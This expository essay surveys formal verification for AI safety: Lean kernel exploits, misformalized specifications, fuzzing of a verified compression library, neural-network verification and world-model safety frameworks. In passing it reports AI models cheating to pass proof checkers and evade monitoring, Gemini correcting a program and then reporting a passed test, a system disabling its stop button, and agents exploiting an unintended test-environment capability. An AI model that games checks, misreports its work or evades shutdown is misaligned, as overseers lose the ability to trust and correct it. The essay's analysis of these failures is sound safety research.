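In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether somebody would publish, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator. To count, the result must appear significant, and experienced Lean users who examine the proof must need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw could be either a bug in Lean or a misleading statement.

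The specialist who bet that this will happen argues that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on theorem proving, because the rewards are automatic, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Lean's release notes attribute the August faults to adversarial testing, but the specialist suspects that models may have found some of them by cheating in training. A model that has learned to get past both Lean's kernel and a company's monitoring could probably fool many people too.

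The other specialist, who writes Lean extensions professionally, also expects more kernel bugs and expects some model to exploit them. The two disagree about how long the deception would last. Exploits tend to be brittle. For example, converting the malformed datatype from the Collatz case back to ordinary Lean code and recompiling it produces an error before it reaches the kernel. Experts can run many such tests on an exported file without the risk of running hostile code, and cheating usually requires unusual commands that a text search can find. This bettor worries most about exploits hidden in enormous proofs, and AI systems already write proofs millions of lines long.

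In mathematics, the second bettor has the better argument, because experts read important results closely and can withdraw a wrong one. That argument doesn't help much with a system that runs code automatically once the checker accepts its proof, because the code may have been running for a day by the time experts find the flaw.

### Verified kernels and Gödel's second theorem

A more ambitious remedy is to prove that the kernel is correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official one and takes the first steps toward verifying it. Because lean4lean is written in Lean, people can use Lean to prove that it accepts only what Lean's rules allow. That proof is unfinished, and complicated datatypes like the one in the Collatz case are among the last parts to formalize. Candle, a proof assistant that Kumar helped develop, already has a proof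 of this kind that covers its machine code.

Such a proof shows that a kernel follows its rules, but the rules could still be inconsistent. Lean can't rule this out on its own. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent theory with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The proof uses Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to "this theory does not prove G":

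1. If the theory is consistent, it doesn't prove G. This is part of Gödel's first theorem.
2. The theory has enough arithmetic to carry out the argument for step 1. So it proves "if this theory is consistent, it does not prove G", which is equivalent to "if this theory is consistent, then G".
3. If the theory also proved its own consistency, it would prove G.
4. By step 1, a consistent theory doesn't prove G, so it doesn't prove its own consistency either.

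A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent. A stronger theory can sometimes prove the first one consistent, but then we have to trust the stronger theory. In practice, few mathematicians worry that Lean's theory is inconsistent. It is only slightly stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, in which nobody has found a contradiction in about a century.

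For safety properties, an evaluator only needs the theory to be consistent, because a consistent theory can't prove a false Π1 claim. If it proved that a program never opens a valve, and the program opened it at step 212, the theory could also prove that the valve opens by reproducing the 212 steps, and would contradict itself. An evaluator doesn't have to believe that the infinite sets in Lean's theory exist or that the axiom of choice is true, only that these assumptions never lead to a contradiction. Consistency doesn't protect against a faulty kernel, which can accept something that is not a proof in the theory.

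A consistent theory can still prove a false claim that something will eventually happen. Suppose we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the standard classical theory of the natural numbers. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the new theory is consistent as long as Peano arithmetic is. It proves that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually stop, although in fact the program runs forever. But if this theory proved that some program never opens a valve, the program would in fact keep the valve shut.

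## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

If the kernel has no bugs and the theory is consistent, an accepted proof establishes its formal statement, but people may have meant something else. A misformalization is a formal statement that differs from the informal claim it is supposed to express. The kernel can't detect one, because it receives only the formal statement and the proof.

Somebody has to judge whether a formal specification matches what people want, and more proofs don't remove that need. A developer can prove that the specification implies a second one, but that only compares two formal statements, and somebody still has to judge whether the second matches what people want.

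### Four faults in a specification

*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* uses the example of sorting a list to raise the question of how anyone knows that they have specified "enough". Each statement in the table is an attempt to formalize "this program sorts lists". In these statements, ordered(*l*) means that no entry of *l* is larger than the next one, and perm(*l*, *m*) means that *l* and *m* contain the same entries, each the same number of times.

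| Fault | Formal statement, for every list *l* | A bad program that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| too weak | ordered(sort(*l*)) | one that always returns the empty list |
| vacuous | if length(*l*) < 0, then ordered(sort(*l*)) and perm(*l*, sort(*l*)) | any program |
| about the wrong object | ordered(sort′(*l*)) and perm(*l*, sort′(*l*)), where sort′ is a simplified copy of the program | any program with a correct copy |
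| missing a requirement | ordered(sort(*l*)) and perm(*l*, sort(*l*)) | one that tries every possible order until it finds the right one |

The empty list is ordered because it has no two entries in the wrong order. The second statement is true of every program because no list has a negative length. In practice, vacuous premises are harder to spot, since they usually combine several conditions that look reasonable separately but can't all be true at once. The last statement describes the output correctly but doesn't limit the running time. A list of 20 entries has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

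One specification can have several faults. *Spec-Harness* (2026) discusses an AI-written specification for a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. For lowercase input, the specification requires only that the result be some capital letter, so it allows turning "a" into "Q". It also excludes inputs such as "+", which the function handles correctly. The verifier accepts the function with this specification, and also with the specification "true", which requires nothing.

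Mistakes that make a formal statement easier to prove are more likely to go unnoticed than those that make it harder, because the proof still succeeds. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes the theorem that every continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. If the translator forgets "non-empty", the statement is false for the empty set, so attempts to prove it will fail. If the translator swaps the quantifiers, it becomes "for every *y* in the set there is an *x* in the set with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)". This is trivial, because *x* can be *y*. An AI system that tries many formal versions of a claim and keeps the ones it can prove will therefore tend to keep those that are too easy.

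### A verified compression library

Lean-zip is the AI-written Lean translation of the compression library zlib. Its main theorem is that for any data *d* under one gigabyte and any compression level *k*,

decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*.

According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), the size limit is a by-product of how the AI built the proof.

This is a strong result, but two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. The evidence that lean-zip implements the zlib format comes partly from tests. The theorem also covers only files that the compress function produced, but an attacker can send any file.

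*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher tested lean-zip in April 2026 by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the tests wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with almost 106 million executions. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other faults.

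One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. An archive's header gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program crash. An attacker could use such a file to make a service unavailable (a denial-of-service attack). The standard unzip program checks the header and handles the file without crashing.

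The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that compiled Lean programs rely on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*. On a 64-bit computer, this sum wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴, so for *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them. Every version of Lean up to that point had this bug.

The first fault was a missing requirement, and the second was in software that the proof assumed to be correct. Neither made the theorem false or its proof invalid.

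### How often AI systems mistranslate

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how well AI systems translate informal mathematics into Lean, using 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language-model judges each gave it at least 9 points out of 10. In one audit, the result of this test matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations. The test rarely accepted a wrong translation but rejected some good ones.

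All eight systems produced translations that compiled but failed the test. The share of statements with such translations ranged from 1.3% to 29.5%, and was highest for an agent that used GPT-5.2 with several tools. The agent wrote valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted its translations for only 57.7% of them all. Human reviewers read all 67 rejected translations that compiled and found 54 of them wrong.

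Much of the problem came from letting the model see Lean's error messages and try again. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model only this tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. Of these, the number that passed the test rose from 45 to 127, but the number that failed rose from 9 to 76. Error messages help a model write valid Lean, but sometimes the easiest way to make a statement compile is to change what it says.

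One of the agent's errors concerned a textbook claim that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the agent's formal version but doesn't contain the identity, so that version is false. One of the two AI judges and one of the three human reviewers gave it 10 out of 10.

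Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, wrote translations that compiled for about 95% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83%. Two AI reviewers then examined the 54 translations that compiled but were rejected, and classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge, and some to textbook statements that were false or ambiguous as written.

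This is to be expected when an imperfect judge grades a good translator. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, the judge correctly rejects 27% of all translations and wrongly rejects 7%, so 79% of its rejections are justified. If only 1% are bad, it correctly rejects 0.9% and wrongly rejects 9.9%, so only 8% of its rejections are justified. As models get better at translating, a judge that was once useful can therefore come to produce mostly false alarms.

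The newer models' overall error rate is unknown, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it graded its own work. Textbook mathematics has settled definitions, so these results probably overstate how well the same models would translate an engineer's safety requirements.

Sometimes a text has several reasonable readings, and only some of them match the formal version. The translation then can't be classified as right or wrong, so *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) includes the verdict "not decidable".

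### Proving an easier statement

In November 2025 Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved, with a proof in Lean, a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for about 30 years. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, commented in the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof didn't appear to help with the harder one from the original paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. The mistake was probably in the English text, so a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved it.

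In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a larger experiment in which another group ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously settled only four of those problems. The answer to one of the others depended on what "density" means. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open.

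A model can also change the thing it was asked to check. In *Lies, damned lies, and proofs*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, writers experienced in formal verification describe giving an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asking for a test. Gemini wrote the test but also corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it passed. This is the third fault in the table, a true result about the wrong object.

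The post also describes a proof that becomes trivial by accident. Someone translates Python programs into Lean and proves that the translation preserves their meaning, but only for programs that stop. The proof is useless to a user who wants to know whether a program can hang. Adding detail about the compiler, the chip or the machinery the software controls makes the formal statement more relevant but also longer, until reading it is as hard as reviewing the code.

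Much of the discussion concerned the section *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*. One commenter agreed with the heading but blamed a lack of effort by Lean's developers rather than any fundamental difficulty. The same commenter writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are at least random and not the work of an adversary. Another suggested writing software in Lean from the start, which would leave only the compiler as a possible gap between the program and the proof. One reply was that most people who program with AI will keep using Python and TypeScript. Someone else had thought the post's point was well known and was sad that the post was needed.

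In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, posted to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) called the rewritten question a "particularly insidious bug". Jones prefers models that show their reasoning, because a user can then see how the model interpreted the question.

### Catching a bad specification

The simplest precaution is to have someone other than the prover write the statement. Adamczewski and Bloom did this for their 68 open conjectures. They took 50 formal statements from an existing library and had AI write the other 18, which Bloom compared with the original problems. Where Erdős's wording could be read in several ways, Bloom chose the reading that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest one. The models then had to prove or disprove exactly that statement, and Comparator checked that they had.

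*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for liblzma, a widely used C library. AI agents write the proofs, one of which is 183,268 lines long. They may also suggest changes to the specifications, but a human must approve each change.

This prevents the prover from choosing an easy target, but it doesn't help if the person who wrote the statement made a mistake. It also works best for famous problems. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) called for files with agreed Lean statements of open problems. Timothy Chow replied that this is much harder for an ordinary theorem in a new paper, because the average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean version matches the text.

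Sometimes a program can serve as the specification. A sorting program that tries every order is too slow to use, but it is easy to see that it is correct. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends writing such a program first, then having AI write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same output.

One can also test a specification on wrong outputs that it should reject. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs for given inputs and counts how many the specification rejects. For the input [3, 1, 2], the wrong outputs might be [], [1, 2] and [1, 2, 2]. The specification "ordered" accepts all three, so it is too weak. Adding "perm" excludes them. Such tests can reveal a weakness only if a person or model proposes a wrong output that exposes it.

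Mutation testing changes the program instead. Typical mutations, such as those in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), replace + with − or "and" with "or", or shift a boundary by one. If the altered program still satisfies the specification, the specification may be too weak. *MutDafny* (2025) created 118,458 altered versions of 794 Dafny programs, and the specifications caught 82% of the altered versions on average. Of 284 uncaught versions that the study analyzed, 77 pointed to a weak specification, but 157 behaved exactly like the original program and 50 were inconclusive.

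A mutation test may also never produce the mistake that would reveal a gap in the specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a function that picks out the odd numbers in a list. Its specification didn't require the numbers to stay in order. One mutation method accepted the specification, but a test with a known correct answer exposed the omission.

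Vacuous statements need a different check. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026), which deals with chip designs, uses a solver to test whether the conditions can ever hold. In the sorting example, this would catch length(*l*) < 0. *P³* has a language model look for specifications that a trivial command can prove or that don't depend on the functions being implemented. The second check would catch the statement about sort′.

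If two people or systems formalize the same claim independently, Lean can check whether their versions are equivalent by proving that each implies the other. When both versions are provable theorems, each trivially implies the other, so Zhang and colleagues also require each proof to use the statement it starts from. They tested 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 equivalent. The other 70 remain undecided because the search found no proof. This method can expose a mistake made by one translator, but not a misunderstanding that both share.

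Other methods look for evidence against a specification. Ye and colleagues correct their benchmark when there is machine-checked evidence that one of its specifications is wrong. The investment firm Paradigm wrote a formal description of Solidity, a blockchain programming language that is fully defined only by its compiler. In *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, Paradigm announces a contest in which people score points for programs that behave differently under the description and the real compiler.

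Someone who knows what the specification is for has to read it. This is difficult when it is long, as a complete formal description of C is, and the matrix example shows that even an expert can be misled by a short one. Missing requirements are the hardest to notice because nothing in the text mentions them. Someone reading lean-zip's theorem would have had to think, unprompted, of archive headers that contain false information.

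### Harm, deception, intent and corrigibility

People may overlook a requirement for sorting, but they agree on what sorting is. They don't agree on a definition of harm. A common proposal in philosophy is that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. To formalize it, let W(*a*) be what happens if a system takes action *a*, let *a*₀ be a default action such as doing nothing, and let *u*(W) measure how well off a person is in W. Then

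*a* harms the person if *u*(W(*a*)) < *u*(W(*a*₀)).

The definition fits many ordinary cases. If the file-management program deletes the only copy of someone's thesis, that person is worse off than if the program had done nothing. If the disk fails by itself, the program has harmed nobody. The definition also doesn't count a painful vaccination as harm if the person ends up better off than without it.

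But suppose the system monitors a patient's heart and stays silent when the heart stops. Doing nothing is the default, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and the monitor counts as having harmed nobody. Anyone can prove that a system that never acts is harmless in this sense. We could make "sound the alarm" the default for heart monitors, but then somebody has to choose a default for every situation. Making the best available action the default doesn't work either, because a program that could give its owner a thousand dollars would count as harming the owner by not doing so.

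The definition also fails when a second cause would have produced the same loss. Suppose one program deletes the thesis at noon and another would have deleted it a minute later. The owner would have lost the thesis anyway, so under the definition the first program did no harm. The second did none either, because it never acted. Refined versions require that the action actually caused the loss, but philosophers disagree about causation too. Neither the definition nor its refinements settle how to measure *u*, or what to do when an action helps one person and harms another.

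Deception is also hard to define formally. To deceive someone is roughly to cause a false belief on purpose, so a formal definition has to identify a purpose inside the system, and there is no agreed way to do this for a neural network. "Every statement the system makes is true" is easier to formalize, but it isn't the same as not deceiving anyone. A system can break this rule by mistake, and it can mislead people while following the rule by choosing which truths to state.

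Corrigibility means, roughly, that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. An obvious way to formalize this is "whenever someone presses the stop button, the system stops within a second." A system that locks the button away satisfies this rule, because nobody ever presses the button. The rule became vacuous after the developer wrote it, through the system's own action. Forbidding the system to influence whether anyone presses the button would be too strict, because it would rule out honestly reporting a malfunction, which might lead someone to press it.

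*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* points out that a specification for a voting system or an AI safety monitor contains value judgments, so someone has to decide what "correct" means. Writing the specification formally doesn't make that decision, but it lets other people see and dispute it.

One reply is that developers can prove narrower properties without waiting for a definition of harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* argues that verifying key parts of a system greatly increases confidence in it, even if nobody can verify everything. In software security, for example, the liblzma proofs rule out only invalid memory accesses and don't show that the library decompresses files correctly. Ruling out such errors is still valuable on any definition of harm. Heartbleed, a single memory error in the encryption library OpenSSL, exposed the private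 communications of millions of people after two years of code review had missed it.

A file manager that provably "never deletes the backup" could still do harm, because a system that pursues a goal may find harmful actions that the rule allows. For example, it could overwrite the backup with zeros. If the developer forbids that too, it could still encrypt the backup and lose the key. Each added rule is worth proving because it prevents a real way of losing data, but a certificate for these two rules should be labeled "never deletes or overwrites the backup", not "harmless".

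## Learned models and the physical world

The file manager is an ordinary program, so its developer can rewrite the code to make a proof easier. A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters rather than on code of this kind. Parameters are numbers that training adjusts automatically. A network can have from a few hundred to many billions of them, and usually nobody knows what a particular one is for. People can still prove some things about neural networks, mainly about small ones or narrow ranges of inputs.

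### Bounds on a network's output

A bounded input–output property is a claim that the output meets some condition for every input in a given range. Take a network with one input, *x*, and two neurons. Each neuron applies the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

We want to prove that *y* ≤ 1.5 for every *x* between −1 and 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, passes a range through the network instead of a single number:

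1. *x* is between −1 and 1, and so is −*x*.
2. ReLU(*x*) is therefore between 0 and 1, and so is ReLU(−*x*).
3. Their sum, *y*, is between 0 and 2.

Every step is correct, but an upper bound of 2 doesn't prove that *y* ≤ 1.5. The claim is still true. Only the first neuron is active when *x* is positive, and only the second when *x* is negative, so *y* is the absolute value of *x* and never exceeds 1. The bound in Step 3 is too high because it adds the two neurons' maxima, although the first neuron reaches 1 only at *x* = 1 and the second only at *x* = −1. So when interval bounds fail to certify a property, the property may be false or the bounds may be too loose.

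Splitting the range of *x* helps. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so *y* is at most 1, and the other half works the same way. But a network with *n* neurons that can each be active or inactive may need up to 2ⁿ cases.

Another option is to track how each neuron depends on *x*. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. When we add these two bounds, *x* cancels out and we get *y* ≤ 1 without splitting into cases. In larger networks such linear bounds are usually too loose on their own, so the best current tools also split into cases where the bounds don't prove the claim.

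### What current verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July 2026, of a yearly competition between these tools. A typical task is to check local robustness. Given a photo that the network labels correctly, the tool must either prove that the label stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, or find such a change that alters the label. The property refers to one photo because nobody can write a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian".

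The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Thirteen tools took part, compared with eight teams the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Researchers chose the tasks with these tools in mind, so a success rate of 94% doesn't mean that the tools can verify 94% of the networks people use.

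| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | the label stays the same |
| image generators | up to 68 million | 5 | a second network puts the obstacle in the image at about the requested distance |
| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | the label stays the same |
| aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | the advice obeys a rule in a range of situations |
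| drone controller | 275 | 6 | the drone keeps moving toward a stable state |

A network's parameter count doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. Interval bounds are fairly tight even in a big network when only a few inputs vary within narrow ranges. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are hard to verify at any size. The two transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, with one standard component replaced by a simpler one, and they labeled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as even VGGNet-16.

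Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but they become less accurate. One network in the competition labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of up to 2/255 for 66.0%. The figures are 57.2% and 35.5% for a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255. Networks trained in the ordinary way label well over 90% of the same photos correctly, but with no guarantee of robustness.

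One set of tasks does concern chatbots. A chatbot might need to recognize when a user is asking whether it is a machine. Researchers generated many rewordings of such a question, used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contains all these lists. The tools had to prove that a small classifier, with 128 hidden neurons, gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but a user's new rewording may land outside the box. Where it lands depends on the larger language model, which the proof doesn't cover.

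### When the verifier itself is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer. An early version of a tool called Agate had the most, 955, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples.

The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When a tool reports that a property holds, it usually supplies nothing to check, so the organizers accept the answer unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, only searches for violations and may report that a property holds if it finds none. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are not sound. SobolBox gave 204 such answers, and only two of its answers of any kind were counted as wrong. An evaluator who saw only those results could easily mistake it for a tool that proves properties.

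A verifier can instead output a proof. For the network with two neurons, the proof could run as follows. Suppose that *y* > 1.5. If *x* ≥ 0, then *y* = *x* and *x* ≤ 1, so 1.5 < 1. If *x* ≤ 0, then *y* = −*x* and −*x* ≤ 1, so again 1.5 < 1. A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole range and that the inequalities in each case add up to a contradiction. For a real network the list of cases can be enormous, but checking each one is still simple arithmetic. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues published a verifier that produces proofs, and others have followed. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a long-term goal.

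Even a correct proof may assume slightly different arithmetic from what the computer does. Many verification methods treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. In 2026 the organizers fixed one version of one program as the reference for checking counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues admit that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right when an output is extremely close to the limit.

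### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

The methods so far don't use any knowledge of what a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work that out from the network's parameters. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it leads to better proofs.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The researchers aimed to prove a lower bound on this accuracy, which, unlike local robustness, depends on the model's behavior on every possible input.

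Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation, applied to the parameters of any model of this design, never returns a number higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the calculation on one model. Since the record is much longer than the theorem, Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

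| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| also replace parts of the model with simpler bounds | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| the same, without a trick for adding bounds | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

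The shorter proofs rely on knowing how the models work. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, almost regardless of position, and then copies the number with the most weight. The second strategy uses the fact that a model that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on inputs that combine them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third strategy makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 more points.

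The bounds get weaker because a proof also has to cover whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1 from the right answer's lead over the runner-up. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 1 in either direction, and a lead of 5 would disappear on fewer than one in a million inputs. But if we can't prove anything about the signs, we have to allow for all 100 effects reducing the lead, by a total of 10, so we can no longer prove that the model gives the right answer. The interval bound of 2 was similarly too high because it combined two worst cases that can't happen together.

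Gross and colleagues had trouble proving a useful error bound for the part of the model that sets the weights. This part is a product of several matrices, and a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, describes the product almost perfectly. Simplifying the whole product therefore leaves only a small error. But when they simplified the matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof established nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. One alternative they suggest is to estimate how errors typically combine, but that would give up the guarantee.

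These models had one layer and lacked some standard transformer components, so the results don't show that the method would work on a large model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use the approach, and treats it as a way to grade explanations. Of two explanations that lead to equally long proofs, the one with the tighter bound captures more of what the model does. Interpretability researchers can use this test even when the bound is far too weak to be a safety guarantee.

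### Adding a model of the world

A proof about a network's output doesn't establish what happens once something acts on that output. Whether a drone stays in the air depends on its controller and on how the drone responds to commands. The drone tasks in the competition therefore include a model of the drone, which is another small neural network trained to approximate the equations for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The proof uses a function that decreases as the modeled drone approaches a stable state, much like a ranking function. A valid proof shows only that the controller stabilizes this network.

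The framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes such a model an explicit component, called the world model, alongside the specification and the verifier. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. The framework grades each component on its own scale:

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Partway up | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| world model (0–5) | none, with the assumptions hidden in the training data | causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
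| specification (0–7) | none | handwritten rules for limited properties (3) | everything people might want, in all contexts |
| verifier (0–10) | no quantitative guarantee | automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses (4) | a sound bound on the chance of failure (9), with a proof that people can read (10) |

Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier of at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. At that level, one knows how much of the system's behavior a check of limited length has covered. Level 10 isn't necessary for formal proofs, since a program can check them.

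A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. A proof that a photo keeps its label reaches level 9 for the verifier and needs no world model, because the property is only about the network's inputs and outputs. But its specification is so narrow that the proof can't show whether a car using the network will hit anyone. A specification about collisions would be more useful, but proving it would require a world model that includes roads, brakes and people.

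People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviors instead of predicting what each person will do. A model might, for example, allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 3 meters per second, and the proof would have to hold for every such path. A larger set is more likely to include what the pedestrian really does, but if it places no limits on how pedestrians move, no moving car can be proved never to hit one.

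### From the model to the real system

A braking example shows what a theorem about a world model can establish. A car at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* stops after *v*²/(2*a*) meters. So if the car is moving at 10 meters per second and its brakes slow it by at least 5 meters per second every second, it stops within 10 meters and won't hit an obstacle 12 meters away.

A proof assistant can check this argument, but not whether the brakes are as strong as it assumes. On an icy road they might slow the car by only 2 meters per second every second. The car would then need 25 meters to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 26 km/h. The theorem would still be true, because it only covers cars that brake hard enough.

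The theorem generally has the form "every system that fits model M has property S". To apply it to a deployed system, we also need the premise "this system fits M". A kernel can check the theorem, but the premise is about a physical object, so the evidence for it comes from measurements and inspections, which can be wrong or out of date. If we are only 99% sure that the system fits the model, the proof alone can't make us more than 99% sure that it is safe. The theorem guarantees nothing about a system that doesn't fit M, just as a realizer of "if A, then B" may do anything when its input doesn't realize A.

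A weaker premise is easier to defend. If the theorem assumes only the braking rate on ice, it applies on almost any road, but the car must then drive no faster than about 25 km/h to stop within 12 meters. A developer can usually gain confidence in the model this way, but the resulting system does less.

The premise can also fail because of a detail that nobody thought to include. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses the same parts of a memory chip so often that bits in neighboring parts flip. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in much the same way, by using a capability of the real test environment that its designers had not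 allowed for.

Kang and Kim point out that developers can't take this premise for granted, as mathematicians do their axioms, because adversaries keep testing it on the deployed system. An accidental mismatch between the model and the system may never matter if nobody looks for it, but attackers do look, and a published proof lists the assumptions to try first.

*The Singapore Consensus*, which drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, says a safety argument has to show both that developers built the system to its specification (verification) and that they built the right system (validation). Its definition of verification includes qualitative justifications as well as proofs. It concludes that the current science of trustworthy AI doesn't cover all the risks, and recommends several layers of defense, including monitoring after deployment.

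### Is the world too complex to model?

An obvious objection to the framework is that no model of the world will ever be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies.

First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a system provably obeys its specification in the model, and the chance that the model goes wrong is at most ε at each step. The system then obeys the specification for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct but falls quickly as *n* grows. With ε = 1/10,000 and one step per second, the guaranteed probability is about 90% after 1,000 steps but only 37% after 10,000, which is less than three hours. Someone also has to estimate ε, and past data may not show how often the model will fail in new situations.

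The second reply is less convincing. It holds that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But someone who wants to cause harm needs only one plan that works, and can choose one that depends only on the parts of the world they understand, while a safety proof needs a model that covers everything the system might do, including things its designers never considered. The system's own knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

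The third reply is that the objection applies to every approach to AI safety. Any argument that a system is safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. I think this is the best of the three replies, though it only shows that the framework is no worse than other approaches in this respect. Dalrymple and colleagues criticize testing because it assumes that test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, but a world model learned from data relies on a similar assumption.

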